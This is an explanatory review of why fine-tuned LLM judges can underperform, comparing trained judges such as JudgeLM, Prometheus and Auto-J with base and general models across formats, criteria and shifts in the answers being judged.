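# Why LLM judges trained on scored answers can underperform on the task they were built for

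## What a trained judge is and what counts as underperforming

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text. Much of what people ask it for, such as an email or advice, has no single right answer. Human readers can grade such answers, but this is slow and costs money, so since about 2023 developers have used other language models for much of the grading, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Developers use the verdicts to compare models and as the reward signal when they train new ones.

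Earlier automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example where this fails badly. A question says that a band released two albums and asks how many it would have produced with two more. One answer is "4". The other breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". ROUGE-1 gives the correct answer 0.00 and the fragment 0.30, because the fragment shares words with the reference sentence. The judge model, which also takes the question as input, gave the correct answer 10 and the fragment 1.

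The simplest kind of judge to make is a prompted judge, which is a strong general model given written instructions to choose the better of two answers to a question. A trained judge is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on answers that already have scores or preferences, so that it can grade new ones. The model it started from is its base model.

### Why train one

Cost was an early reason to train a judge instead of prompting GPT-4, the usual choice at the time. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated that using GPT-4 to grade four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. They also objected that a company can change the model behind its interface, which makes earlier evaluations impossible to repeat. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) added privacy as a reason, since a judge on someone else's server receives all the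 data it grades. Owning the judge also gives control over it, including the criteria it learns.

Small trained judges can save a lot of compute. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on checking factual claims, first used a judge with 32 billion parameters to score a model during its training, then replaced it with eight trained judges of 400 million parameters each. Each training run then took 48 GPU-hours instead of 240, plus a one-time 24 GPU-hours to train the judges. The claim checker's average in-domain score fell from 86.3 to 85.8.

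Privacy and reproducibility, though, are reasons to run an open model on one's own machines, not to train it. *SLMJury* (2026) tried sixteen models as judges. The best, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, agreed with the reference verdicts 89.55% of the time across eight benchmarks without any judge training, and a 4-billion-parameter model reached 87.81%. The open models of 2023 were much weaker judges. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured one of them, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, at 29.8% agreement with human verdicts. The two papers used different tests, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. Still, the case for training was nearly self-evident in 2023, while a developer today has to make it by comparing the trained judge with the untrained model.

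### Making a judge

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual procedure for training a judge as collecting data, setting a prompt, and then fine-tuning a model.

Each training example holds a question, one or two answers, and a label, which is a score or verdict, often with an explanation. The questions usually come from public collections of instructions. Other models, called generators, write the answers, and people or a stronger model, called the teacher model, supply the labels. Builders' methods vary widely. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write nearly everything. It expanded 50 hand-written scoring guides (rubrics) into 1,000, wrote 20,000 instructions to fit them, and produced five answers to each instruction, one written to earn each score from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues started from pairs of answers that people had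 already voted on, asked GPT-4 to judge them, and threw out the judgements that contradicted the human vote, which left 3,436 pairs.

The prompt template then settles what kind of verdict the judge can give. In pairwise judging it chooses the better of two answers to the same question. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write this as

$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \longrightarrow (C, \hat{V})$$

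where $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the answers, $C$ is an optional explanation and $\hat{V}$ is the verdict. In pointwise scoring the judge sees one answer and gives it a score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Some pointwise judges also receive a rubric and a model answer worth full marks.

Pairwise judges have a known weakness: swapping the two answers can change the verdict. Zhu and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, therefore trained on every pair in both orders. Testers guard against the same weakness with consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. If $P$ is the set of test pairs, $V^*$ the correct verdict, and $\bar{x}$ the input $x$ with its answers swapped, then

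$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{V}(x)=V^*(x) \wedge \hat{V}(\bar{x})=V^*(\bar{x})\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when both verdicts are right and 0 otherwise. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. One that picks at random each time scores about 25%, so a consistent accuracy of 40% is poor but better than guessing.

For the fine-tuning itself, builders have three methods:

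- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce a good judgement word by word. The input is the question with its answers, and the target is the right verdict, usually with an explanation from the teacher model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two judgements of the same input, one right and one wrong, and makes the right one more probable relative to the wrong one. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as learning from preference pairs without an explicit reinforcement learning loop. The "preference" here is between two judgements. It is easy to confuse with the preference between two answers that the judge is supposed to express.
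- Reinforcement learning (RL) can do without the teacher's text. The model writes its own judgements, and the training procedure rewards those whose final verdict matches the label.

The judge in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) predicts whether a user will play or skip a recommended item. If the user played it, the SFT target is "play", and the DPO pair ranks "play" above "skip". For longer judgements, the builders need examples of both right and wrong ones. Singh and colleagues asked GPT-4o for several judgements of each input and sorted them by whether they matched the known correct verdict. They used the right ones for SFT and pairs of right and wrong ones for DPO.

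*Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives a typical recipe for RL. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model made five attempts at each pair, and each attempt earned 1 for the correct verdict, even if the reason for it was bad, and 0 for anything else. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this kind of training dominant, but points out the drawback that every word of the judgement gets the same credit, including the passage where the judge chooses its criteria.

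Four judges from 2023 appear often in research on trained judges, largely because their makers released both the models and the data. The table lists them as historical background. All four were trained with SFT, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) distinguishes this early approach from that of later judges such as SFR-Judge, which was trained with DPO on 680,000 preference pairs.

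| Judge (2023) | Makers | Base model | Source of answers | Source of labels | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Zhu and colleagues | Vicuna, 7B to 33B | 11 open models | GPT-4 | Pairwise, with a score for each answer |
| PandaLM | Wang and colleagues | LLaMA | 5 fine-tuned open models | GPT-3.5, keeping verdicts that survived a swap | Pairwise, ties allowed |
| Auto-J | Li and colleagues | LLaMA-2-Chat, 13B | Public preference datasets | GPT-4, with human votes as a filter on pairs | Pairwise and pointwise |
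| Prometheus | Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat, 7B and 13B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Pointwise, 1 to 5, with rubric and reference answer |

(B stands for billions of parameters. Huang and colleagues list Auto-J's labels as human, but its makers describe GPT-4 judgements, and only the pairwise ones passed through the human filter.)

### Four things "underperforms" can mean

The target task is the grading a judge is meant to do in use, with particular questions, answers, criteria and scale. Makers often report the judge's score on an in-domain test set instead, which is test data from the same procedure as the training data. Kim and colleagues built one of their several test sets this way. Even a sound in-domain score can fail to show how well a judge does the target task. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the target task was supplying a reward for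 training other models. Fine-tuning brought Qwen3 judges much closer to a reference judge on questions from the same data mixture, but those scores did not accurately reflect how well the judges worked as a reward.

So a claim that a trained judge underperforms needs a "than what", and there are at least four candidates.

One point of comparison is the judge's own in-domain score. A drop from that score on the target task may mean that the judge's skill did not carry over, or that the target task is harder for all judges. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) compared judges on an in-domain test and on one with human scores from a different source, using correlation with the reference scores (1 is perfect agreement in trend, 0 is none). GPT-5.2, used with prompting alone, fell from 0.844 to 0.684 in English. An equal drop in a trained judge would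 not be evidence of a problem specific to its training.

The clearest way to measure the effect of training is to compare a judge with its untrained base model on the same test. In its developers' own test, Auto-J agreed with human verdicts 55.0% of the time, compared with 29.8% for its base model. Singh and colleagues used DPO to train a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on answers from weak generators and tested it on answers from stronger ones; consistent accuracy rose from 38.03% to 65.36%. But training can also lower a judge's scores. Zubiaga and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of one model on the same data. In English, the 70-billion-parameter model improved from 0.803 to 0.900 on the in-domain test but fell from 0.594 to 0.440 on the out-of-domain test. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on both tests, but its out-of-domain score of 0.393 was still well below the untrained larger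 model's.

Someone choosing a judge cares more about how it compares with a stronger general model, because they could use that model instead. Auto-J underperforms by this standard, since GPT-4 scored higher on the same test, at 62.3%. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the early judges did well on their own test sets but trailed GPT-4 elsewhere. The standard changes with every new model release, so a judge can start to underperform without changing itself. A shortfall is not always a reason to reject a judge. In *DecomposeRL*, losing half a point to use a fifth of the computing looks worthwhile.

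The last comparison is with a trivial rule that requires no understanding of the answers, such as flipping a coin, choosing the longer answer, or always giving the most common score. All four 2023 judges did worse than a coin flip, scoring below 50%, when Huang and colleagues gave them pairs in which the wrong answer looked more polished.

An invented case shows how these comparisons come apart. A company wants a judge to choose the better of two draft replies to a customer. It trains a small model on 20,000 pairs with a teacher model's verdicts, and the judge reaches 88% consistent accuracy on an in-domain test set. The company then asks its support staff for verdicts on 1,000 pairs of real drafts, which is the target task, and gets these results:

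- trained judge: 66%
- its base model, with the same prompt: 58%
- a leading general model, prompted: 79%
- the rule "choose the longer reply": 61%

The judge beats its base model by 8 points and the length rule by 5, so training worked. But it scores 22 points below its own in-domain score and 13 below the general model, so the company could rent a much better judge.

With 1,000 pairs, the standard error on each figure is about 1.5 points, so the judge's lead over the length rule is fairly thin, and with 100 pairs the same lead would mean little. The lead also depends on the batch: if the longer reply deserves to win 70% of the time, a judge at 66% does worse than the length rule.

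Judges may fall short for reasons that arise at different stages, from labeling to testing. The training labels may be wrong, or bunched on a few scores that the judge then overuses. If a surface feature such as length predicts the labels well, the judge may learn to score by that feature instead. Fine-tuning on one format may turn a general model into a classifier for that format. After training, the questions change, and new generators write answers unlike those the judge was trained on. A flawed test can also hide a real shortfall or suggest one that doesn't exist.

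## Does fine-tuning turn a judge into a narrow classifier?

The best-known explanation for the shortfall comes from Huang and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2024 and came out in revised form in ACL Findings in 2025. They argue that fine-tuning turns a general language model into a classifier, a program that sorts one kind of input into a fixed set of outputs. Their argument has five premises:

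1. A trained judge does well in the format it learned and badly in others.
2. It often prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain right one.
3. Telling it to judge by a different criterion, such as safety, makes little difference.
4. Worked examples and requests to reason first, which help general models, do not help it.
5. Very different models trained on the same labels give much the same verdicts.

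They conclude that training on one task with one fixed prompt made the model lose its general ability and overfit, meaning it fits its training data so closely that it fails elsewhere.

There is good evidence that the 2023 judges depended on the formats they were trained on. The evidence that training made them lose an ability is much weaker, mainly because Huang and colleagues report no results for the untrained base models. Later studies do report them, and in most of those comparisons the trained judge outperforms its base model.

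### Judges on each other's tests

Huang and colleagues ran the four released judges on each other's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. They also tested them on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, although all four judges had trained on single exchanges.

| Judge | JudgeLM test (pairs, % correct) | PandaLM test (pairs, % correct) | Auto-J test (pairs, % agreement) | Prometheus test (single answers, correlation) | MT-Bench (% correct) |
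|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 | 53.2 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 | – |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 | 66.9 |

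Prometheus is the clearest case. It beats GPT-4 on the test built for Prometheus, but it got only 24.6% of pairs right on JudgeLM's test when it had to score both answers in one reply. Accuracy rose to 54.2% when the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores. So about half of its gap to GPT-4 came from the format of the task. Ties may explain some of the rest, since two answers often get the same score on a five-point scale.

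Judges trained on pairs can also do poorly on single answers. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained on pairs, and on Prometheus's single answers they reached correlations of only about 0.4. Although JudgeLM's training included scoring each answer in a pair, it did not include scoring a single answer with a rubric.

Pairwise judges can still do well on each other's tests. Auto-J scored higher on PandaLM's test than PandaLM did, and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM there. Auto-J is nearly twice PandaLM's size, which may explain some of its lead, but a judge overfitted to its own dataset should not do this well on another's. Auto-J also trained in both formats, and its 0.614 on the Prometheus test is close to GPT-3.5's 0.636. The cross-tests therefore support a smaller claim than overfitting to the training data, namely that these judges can use the format or formats they trained on.

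The MT-Bench scores are harder to interpret. Multi-turn conversations were new to all four judges, but they may also be hard for any model of that size and generation, with or without judge training.

The training method may matter too. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judges of images and text on a pairwise test that none of them had trained on. A judge trained with SFT on several tasks struggled with the pairs, even though it had already learned the criteria behind them. A judge trained with reinforcement learning, which reasons in writing before its verdict, handled the new format, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 60.6% for matching images to text and 82.2% for safety. All four 2023 judges were trained with SFT, so part of what Huang and colleagues found may be due to that method, though this evidence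 comes from one project and one pairwise test.

### Changing the instructions

Huang and colleagues next tested the judges on grading one quality at a time, using HaluEval for factual accuracy, ToxicChat for toxicity and SALAD-Bench for safety. On HaluEval's question-answering items, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time and Prometheus 47.9%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4.

They then repeated the tests with the judges' original prompts, which do not name the quality being judged. A judge that follows its instructions should do worse without the criterion. Auto-J instead rose from 58.3% to 59.6% on those HaluEval items and from 87.4% to 87.7% on ToxicChat. Prometheus improved slightly on all four of its tests. The researchers concluded that both judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

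One of the paper's own results does not fit the claim that the judge ignores instructions. On SALAD-Bench, Auto-J scored 86.9% with the safety prompt and only 71.8% without it. The safety prompt also removed the option of calling a tie, which may account for part of the gain, but even then Auto-J was following a changed instruction. SALAD-Bench uses pairs of answers, while the other tests had Auto-J score answers one at a time, so perhaps it could apply a new criterion when comparing answers but not when scoring them individually.

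The prompting tests also provide a mix of strong and weak evidence. The researchers put two to four worked examples in the prompt, or asked the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. With examples, JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test fell from 68.2% to 41.1%, while PandaLM's own accuracy did not change. When asked to reason first, both judges kept using their old output format and produced no reasoning. This failure to follow a simple instruction is probably the study's best evidence of narrowing, because it doesn't depend on accuracy scores.

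The contrast with general models is less clear than Huang and colleagues describe. They write that the proprietary models gained by a large margin from both techniques. On PandaLM's test, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.4% to 70.0% with reasoning and to 70.7% with examples. But GPT-4 gained only 1.3 points with reasoning, and its score fell from 75.8% to 64.9% with examples. So a judge may get worse when it sees examples even if its training did not damage it.

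The published version adds an experiment on reasoning during training. The researchers retrained JudgeLM to write its explanation before its scores, using either the dataset's original explanations or new ones by OpenAI's o1-preview. Both versions did worse than a judge trained on scores alone:

| Training data for JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM test (% correct) | SALAD-Bench (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 72.7 | 85.6 |
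| Original explanations, then scores | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| o1-preview explanations, then scores | 66.5 | 72.4 |

They take this as evidence that even high-quality reasoning does not help a trained judge. But o1-preview received each score in advance and wrote reasoning to justify it. Training on that reasoning may teach a model to justify a score without teaching it to find the right one. Reinforcement learning does not depend on reasoning written this way.

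### Three models, one set of labels

For their last premise, Huang and colleagues trained three new judges on each of the four datasets:

- **Vicuna-7B, writing.** The model writes its verdict in words, as JudgeLM does.
- **Vicuna-7B, classifying.** The prompt and training settings are the same, but a new final layer outputs only a class or a score.
- **DeBERTaV3-large, classifying.** This model is about 20 times smaller and its design suits reading text, not writing it.

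If judging relied on Vicuna's ability to write, the writing version should have done better than the other two. On JudgeLM's test, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, in the order listed. On the Prometheus test, their correlations with the labels were 0.826, 0.846 and 0.835. DeBERTa fell behind only on Auto-J's test, where it scored 31.7% against the writing Vicuna's 47.6%. This may be because DeBERTa can read only 512 tokens (word pieces) and many items in that test are longer.

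On the Prometheus test, the three judges' scores also correlated at 0.954 to 0.977 with one another, but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues infer that all three are classifiers fitted to the same labels.

Some agreement is bound to occur between judges that track the same labels. A partial correlation removes that part and leaves the correlation between their errors:

$$r_{\text{err}} = \frac{\rho_{12}-\rho_{1y}\,\rho_{2y}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{1y}^2)(1-\rho_{2y}^2)}}$$

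Here $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between two judges' scores, and $\rho_{1y}$ and $\rho_{2y}$ are their correlations with the labels. The published figures give about 0.87 for the two Vicuna judges and about 0.05 for the writing Vicuna and GPT-4. So the trained judges make errors on the same answers and in the same direction, while GPT-4's errors are nearly unrelated to theirs.

The three trained judges probably agree with one another because they learned the same easy regularities in the data and missed the same subtler ones. GPT-4 may catch some of the subtler ones because it produced the labels. Label noise is a less likely explanation. If each label were a sensible score plus random noise, models that learned the sensible part would agree with one another, and their shared "errors" would just be the noise. But GPT-4 would then agree better with the trained judges than with the labels,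 at a correlation of roughly 0.9. It actually agrees less with the judges (0.63) than with the labels (0.742).

The training data shaped the verdicts far more than the choice of model did, which supports Huang and colleagues, but this doesn't show that Vicuna lost any abilities. All three models were compared on test sets that match their training data, so the similarity of their verdicts doesn't reveal what else each model can do. Finding out would require giving the three judges a task outside the training data, such as a new format or criterion.

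### What could the base models do?

Showing that a judge lost an ability requires comparing it with its base model, but Huang and colleagues' results tables include no base models from before judge training. The omission matters because the base models of 2023 were weak. PandaLM's base, LLaMA, was trained only to predict text, so it had little ability to follow instructions in the first place. Auto-J's base, LLaMA-2-Chat, was a far weaker judge than Auto-J. If LLaMA-2-Chat already failed to follow requests to judge by a particular criterion, Auto-J may have inherited the fault.

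Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) provide some of the missing comparisons in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style reveals little about which is right. The researchers then compared judges trained by the company Skywork with the Llama models those judges were trained from.

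| Share of pairs judged correctly (%) | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 40.9 |
| Skywork judge, 8B | 51.3 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 51.3 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Skywork judge, 70B | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |

The trained judges lead by 12.6 and 5.1 points. A good part of both gains comes from mathematics, and there is no gain in coding. The larger model's 5.1-point lead is 18 pairs out of 350, which could be luck. The prompts also differ. The Llama models had to answer the question themselves first and could call a tie, while the Skywork judges always picked a winner.

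Most of the other trained judges did badly on the same test. PandaLM scored 13.1%, JudgeLM-7B 25.1% and Auto-J 36.6%, all below the 50% that Tan and colleagues treat as chance, although random guessing in both orders gives only about 25%. Training can improve a judge and still leave it with a low score. The 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, a successor to Prometheus, scored 34.9%, while its base model, Mistral-7B, scored 7.4% with one prompt and 6.6% with another. (Tan and colleagues give 38.3% for Prometheus 2 in their comparison with the base model, but that is its score on the knowledge questions.) Mistral chose the first answer in 624 of 700 judgements with the first prompt and called a tie in 618 with the second.

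*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also compared trained judges with their base models and found that fine-tuning made their judgements more robust.

Being a classifier isn't necessarily a handicap, either. Skywork also trained a reward model on Llama-3.1-8B, which reads an answer and outputs nothing but a number. It is narrower than any of the judges above, and it got 62.3% of the JudgeBench pairs right, ahead of both the Skywork judge of the same size and the prompted Llama. (The test favours it somewhat, since a model that scores answers one at a time cannot change its verdict when the order changes.)

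These results counter only part of the original argument. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can choose the better of two answers, which judges like Skywork's already do. The gains therefore show that judging skill carries over to hard questions in a familiar format, but they provide little evidence about new formats or criteria, where the case for narrowing is strongest.

Zubiaga and colleagues provide the best evidence that judge training can make a model worse than its base. On their English out-of-domain test, it made the 70-billion-parameter model worse and the 8-billion-parameter model better. Perhaps a more capable base model has more performance to lose. Two models are limited evidence, but this explanation would also fit Mistral-7B, which had almost none to lose. If it is right, narrowing would become a bigger worry as base models improve.

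### Newer judges on custom criteria, code and novelty

Three studies from 2026 put more recent specialised models against general ones.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested models on custom criteria, such as whether an answer reveals personal information or could harm a brand's reputation. It compared Prometheus 2 and four safety filters (models trained to flag undesirable text) with a basic prompt to Qwen2.5 7B, a general model about the same size as most of them. Every specialised model did worse than Qwen on average. Prometheus 2, which its makers designed for custom criteria, beat Qwen only on personal information. Granite 3 Guardian, one of the filters, beat Qwen on four of the six tasks within its intended use.

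The narrowing argument predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Prometheus 2 is built on the older Mistral 7B, so Qwen may be a better starting point. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that Prometheus 2 did worse because they asked it for a yes-or-no verdict, which it had not been trained to give, or because it had no reference answers. The study is also small, with 534 items across eight datasets, all labelled by one person.

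Code evaluation allows a better comparison because one of the trained judges was tested alongside its own base model. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 judges predict which of two AI outputs a developer prefers across three kinds of work: completing code in a file, editing code on request, and getting help in a chat. Overall accuracy here means consistent accuracy.

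| Overall accuracy (%) | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 46.4 | 31.8 | 27.8 |
| Skywork judge, 70B | 48.6 | 32.0 | 51.6 |
| Atla Selene 1, 70B (trained judge) | 46.0 | 30.4 | 24.4 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B (trained judge) | 29.6 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 54.2 | 40.8 | 51.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 55.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |

Mittal and colleagues conclude that trained judges do not reliably beat general models, and the table supports this. The Skywork judge matches its own base model on completion and edits and does far better on chat. The chat gain comes mostly from changing its verdict less often when the two responses are swapped. Among pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the base model was right more often (66.8% against 61.9%), so training made the judge more consistent, which is useful, but did not bring its verdicts closer to what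 developers want.

The third study, *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models assess the novelty of an academic paper, given the passages in which its authors describe their contribution. The benchmark pairs 1,684 papers with human reviewers' comments on their novelty. Eight of the models were trained on peer reviews, and eleven were general-purpose. The specialised models write assessments instead of scores, so they are only similar to trained judges, but the same question about narrowing applies.

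The specialised models varied widely in how many of the human reviewers' points they covered. SEA-S covered 25.8% and Reviewer2 covered 4.1%, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4o. Reviewer2's coverage fell to 0.1% when the prompt included examples and to zero when it included retrieved background material, while GPT-4o's stayed between 22% and 24% throughout. Wu and colleagues examined Reviewer2's output and found that it often didn't follow the instructions. They suspect that training on very specific prompts weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions.

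That is almost exactly the diagnosis Huang and colleagues made of the 2023 judges, and it has the same gap, because Wu and colleagues did not run Reviewer2's base model. But SEA-S was also trained on peer reviews and did not fail, which suggests that such training doesn't always narrow a model this badly. How the developers trained each model, and on what base, seems to matter more than specialisation itself. The scores also deserve some caution, because reviews score higher when they resemble human ones, and GPT-5 scores well below the older GPT-4o on coverage.

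### What training changed inside one judge

All the evidence so far comes from judges' outputs. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) looked at the computation inside Themis, a judge trained from Llama-3-8B that rates text such as summaries from 1 to 5. They wanted to know whether a judge finds the specific fault in a text or just gives a rating that fits patterns in its training data.

They took news summaries and had GPT-4o insert one small error in each, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or a misspelling. They then used causal tracing. The judge reads the faulty summary, but at one point inside the network the researchers substitute the values from its reading of the clean version. If the rating recovers, that point carries information about the error. They measure the recovery as

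$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $X$ is a measure of the judge's preference among ratings. An effect of 1 means that the substitution fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means that it changed nothing.

Themis has 32 layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The earliest layers register errors at the altered words. Around layers 13 to 15, attention moves this information to the last position in the input, where the model produces its rating. The MLPs in later layers turn the information into a score, which becomes readable at about layer 26.

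Vasava and Jiang then traced the base model, Llama-3-8B, on the same summaries with the same prompt and found most of the process already there. Attention moved the information at the same depth, and the later MLPs contributed about as much as in Themis (an average effect of 0.131, against 0.125 in Themis). The main differences were in the early MLPs and in when the rating settled. In Themis, the MLPs below layer 15 contributed much less at the last position (0.010, against 0.056 in the base model), so the early layers were used for comparison and routing. The rating settled at layer 26 in Themis and layer 28 in the base model.

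So judge training adjusted mechanisms the base model already had. This counts against the idea that a trained judge just maps surface features to scores, at least for Themis on summaries. It doesn't show whether Themis can still do other tasks, since both models got the same task in the same format.

The two models differ more in their behaviour. The base model changed its rating in only about 39% of the pairs, and Themis did so much more often, so training made the model far more responsive to errors. But Vasava and Jiang traced only pairs where the rating changed, so their analysis leaves out the errors that a judge overlooks, where a reliance on surface patterns would be easiest to see.

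## New questions and new models: shifts in what is judged

The questions and the models being judged change even if the judging format stays the same. A difference between a judge's training data and the data it later evaluates is called a distribution shift.

Singh and colleagues ran the most controlled test of how much such shifts reduce a judge's accuracy. On mathematics problems, training a judge on answers from the models it would later grade raised its accuracy by about four points on average, and training it on the same questions raised it by about five. Some of the drop in accuracy on new models may not come from the judge's training, though, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder for any judge to catch.

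### Two inputs that can change separately

Singh and colleagues write the distribution of a pairwise judge's inputs as a product:

$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}$$

$\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution of questions, which covers their subjects and difficulty. $\mathcal{R}$ is the distribution of answers, which covers style and the typical strengths and errors of the models that write them. A new exam changes $\mathcal{Q}$, and a new model changes $\mathcal{R}$. (An answer obviously depends on its question, so the product is best read as a list of what an experimenter can vary.)

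The experiments used two collections of questions with known correct answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to the sciences. Nine open models, called generators, answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four "weak" generators got 17–26% of their attempts right, and five "strong" ones got 42–50%. The strong generators are mostly newer or larger, so moving from weak to strong answers simulates how models change over time.

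Every pair contains one right and one wrong answer from the same generator, as in JudgeBench. The weak and strong sets use the same questions, so harder questions can't explain a drop in performance on strong answers.

The researchers trained judges from three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. They trained each one with SFT, DPO and a combination of the two, once on weak answers and once on strong ones, which gives nine matched pairs of judges for DeepScaleR. The MMLU-Pro results cover only Mistral's two models, which gives six pairs. No judge was trained on answers from its own base model.

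### What the judges lost and gained

The paper's appendix lists every judge's consistent accuracy, including these DeepScaleR figures for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. "Seen" questions appeared in training, but the answers to them are new.

| Consistent accuracy (%) | Weak answers, unseen questions | Strong answers, unseen questions | Weak answers, seen questions | Strong answers, seen questions |
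|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.81 | 29.14 | 33.87 | 28.72 |
| Trained on weak answers | 56.72 | 53.26 | 61.39 | 56.41 |
| Trained on strong answers | 58.82 | 60.86 | 62.25 | 67.30 |

Singh and colleagues define five measures from such figures. Let $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ be the accuracy of a judge trained on answers of type $t$ and tested on answers of type $e$. The test questions are unseen unless the subscript gives the question type.

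FutureProof is the change when a judge trained on weak answers moves to strong ones:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}) = 53.26 - 56.72 = -3.46$$

RefreshAdvantage is the gain on strong answers from having trained on strong answers:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) = 60.86 - 53.26 = 7.60$$

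BackCompatibility makes the same comparison between judges on weak answers:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}) = 58.82 - 56.72 = 2.10$$

CompatibilityShift is the change when a judge trained on strong answers moves to weak ones:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) = 58.82 - 60.86 = -2.04$$

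QuestionGen is the change from seen to unseen questions, with the type of answer held fixed. For the judge trained on weak answers it is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{weak, unseen}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak, seen}}(J_{\text{weak}}) = 56.72 - 61.39 = -4.67$$

and for the one trained on strong answers it is 60.86 − 67.30 = −6.44.

Doing the same sums for every judge gives these results:

| Measure (percentage points) | DeepScaleR, range | DeepScaleR, average | MMLU-Pro, range |
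|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | −3.4 to +1.9 | −1.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| QuestionGen | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.9 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, and every judge gained from retraining on strong ones. With SFT alone the DeepScaleR gain was 2 points at most. With DPO or the combination it was 4.0 to 7.6 points. (The paper's text credits the 7.6 to the 24-billion-parameter judge trained with DPO, but the appendix gives that judge 4.4. The 7.6 belongs to the Ministral judge in the example.)

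Retraining only slightly lowers a judge's performance on older material. Judges trained on strong answers scored 1.1 points lower on weak answers, on average, than judges trained on weak ones. The largest DPO judge lost 2.3 points on DeepScaleR, although the paper's abstract describes the DPO judges as consistently improving in this comparison.

The drops are also small compared with the gains from training. On strong DeepScaleR answers, even the judge that gained least from training on weak answers beat its untrained base model by 6 points. So judges keep most of the benefit of training when they score answers from a new generation of models.

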